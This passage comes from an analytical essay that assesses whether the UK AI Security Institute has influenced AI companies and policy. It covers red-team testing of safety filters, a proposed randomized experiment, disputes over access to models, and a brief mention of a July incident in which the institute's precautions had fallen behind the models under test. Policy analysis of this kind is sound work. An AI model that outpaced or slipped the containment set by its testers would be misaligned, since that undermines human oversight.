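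It is also hard to tell whether an institute caused a larger change at a company. On the day UK AISI published its letter, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. There is no evidence that the institute influenced the decision, though the timing might suggest that British pressure worked. Anthropic has its own safety researchers and had been calling for a slower pace since September.

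Most success stories come from people who benefit from telling them. Companies want to look responsible, institutes want funding, and ministers want credit for creating the institutes. Their accounts may be accurate, but they have little reason to publicise a test that made no difference.

A modest experiment could avoid several of these problems. A developer with ten similar filters could choose five at random, let an institute attack them, and then repair the flaws the institute finds. Outside testers who did not know which five had been chosen would then attack all ten and record how long each took to break. If the filters the institute had tested lasted much longer, the institute's work would be the likely reason. The developer could repair the other five before release, so users would not get weaker protection. With ten filters, the experiment could detect only a large effect, and it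 would measure resistance to attack rather than harm, but it would still provide much better evidence than exists now.

### Highly effective, or no longer fit for purpose?

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, judged that UK AISI had been "highly effective" over its three years. Their main evidence is that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, that non-profits around the world use its software, and that it brought skilled technical people into government at lower salaries than companies pay. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

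The evidence supports a narrower claim, since none of it measures outcomes. The vulnerabilities are only outputs until someone repairs them, though some companies have described repairs. Outsiders use the institute's software and have written add-ons for it, so the evidence of uptake does not come only from the institute. Recruitment is an achievement in a civil service that struggles to compete for such people, but it makes good work possible without showing what the work accomplished. The spread of similar bodies shows that other governments liked the idea, but some of them decided to create one before UK AISI had many results to show. The United States announced its own institute in the same week as Britain.

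Three weeks earlier, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Writing in The House, a magazine about Parliament, she credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but describes it as treading a delicate path.

How to judge UK AISI's influence depends on its purpose. It was set up to study advanced AI and inform the government, and the April and November letters are good evidence that it does. It was never able to stop a release, and anyone who now expects it to is asking it to do a regulator's job. Criticism of its existing work is stronger. Anthropic left it out of the tests for Mythos 5.1, and the institute cannot inform anyone about a model it has no access to. Its July incident also showed that its precautions had fallen behind the models it was testing.

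The government usually defends itself by citing the institute's resources. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the exclusion from Anthropic's model in Parliament, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced institute in the world. This is probably true, but funding does not show what the institute has achieved, and the question was about access.

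Comparisons between institutes also tend to describe how the work is organised without measuring the effects. J-AISI's status report compares the arrangements of four governments and notes that Britain, unlike Japan, makes policy and technical decisions within one ministry. This could plausibly help a finding reach a minister faster, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by following similar findings through both governments and recording how long each took to produce a decision.

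Counting publications is not a fair way to compare the institutes. It would favour UK AISI because it is more open than US CAISI, even if a secret CAISI report had prevented serious harm.

The MPs' proposal for a separate regulator could make UK AISI's influence easier to see. At present a company can ignore the institute without explaining why. A regulator would normally have to give reasons for delaying or allowing a release, and it could cite the institute's findings it relied on.
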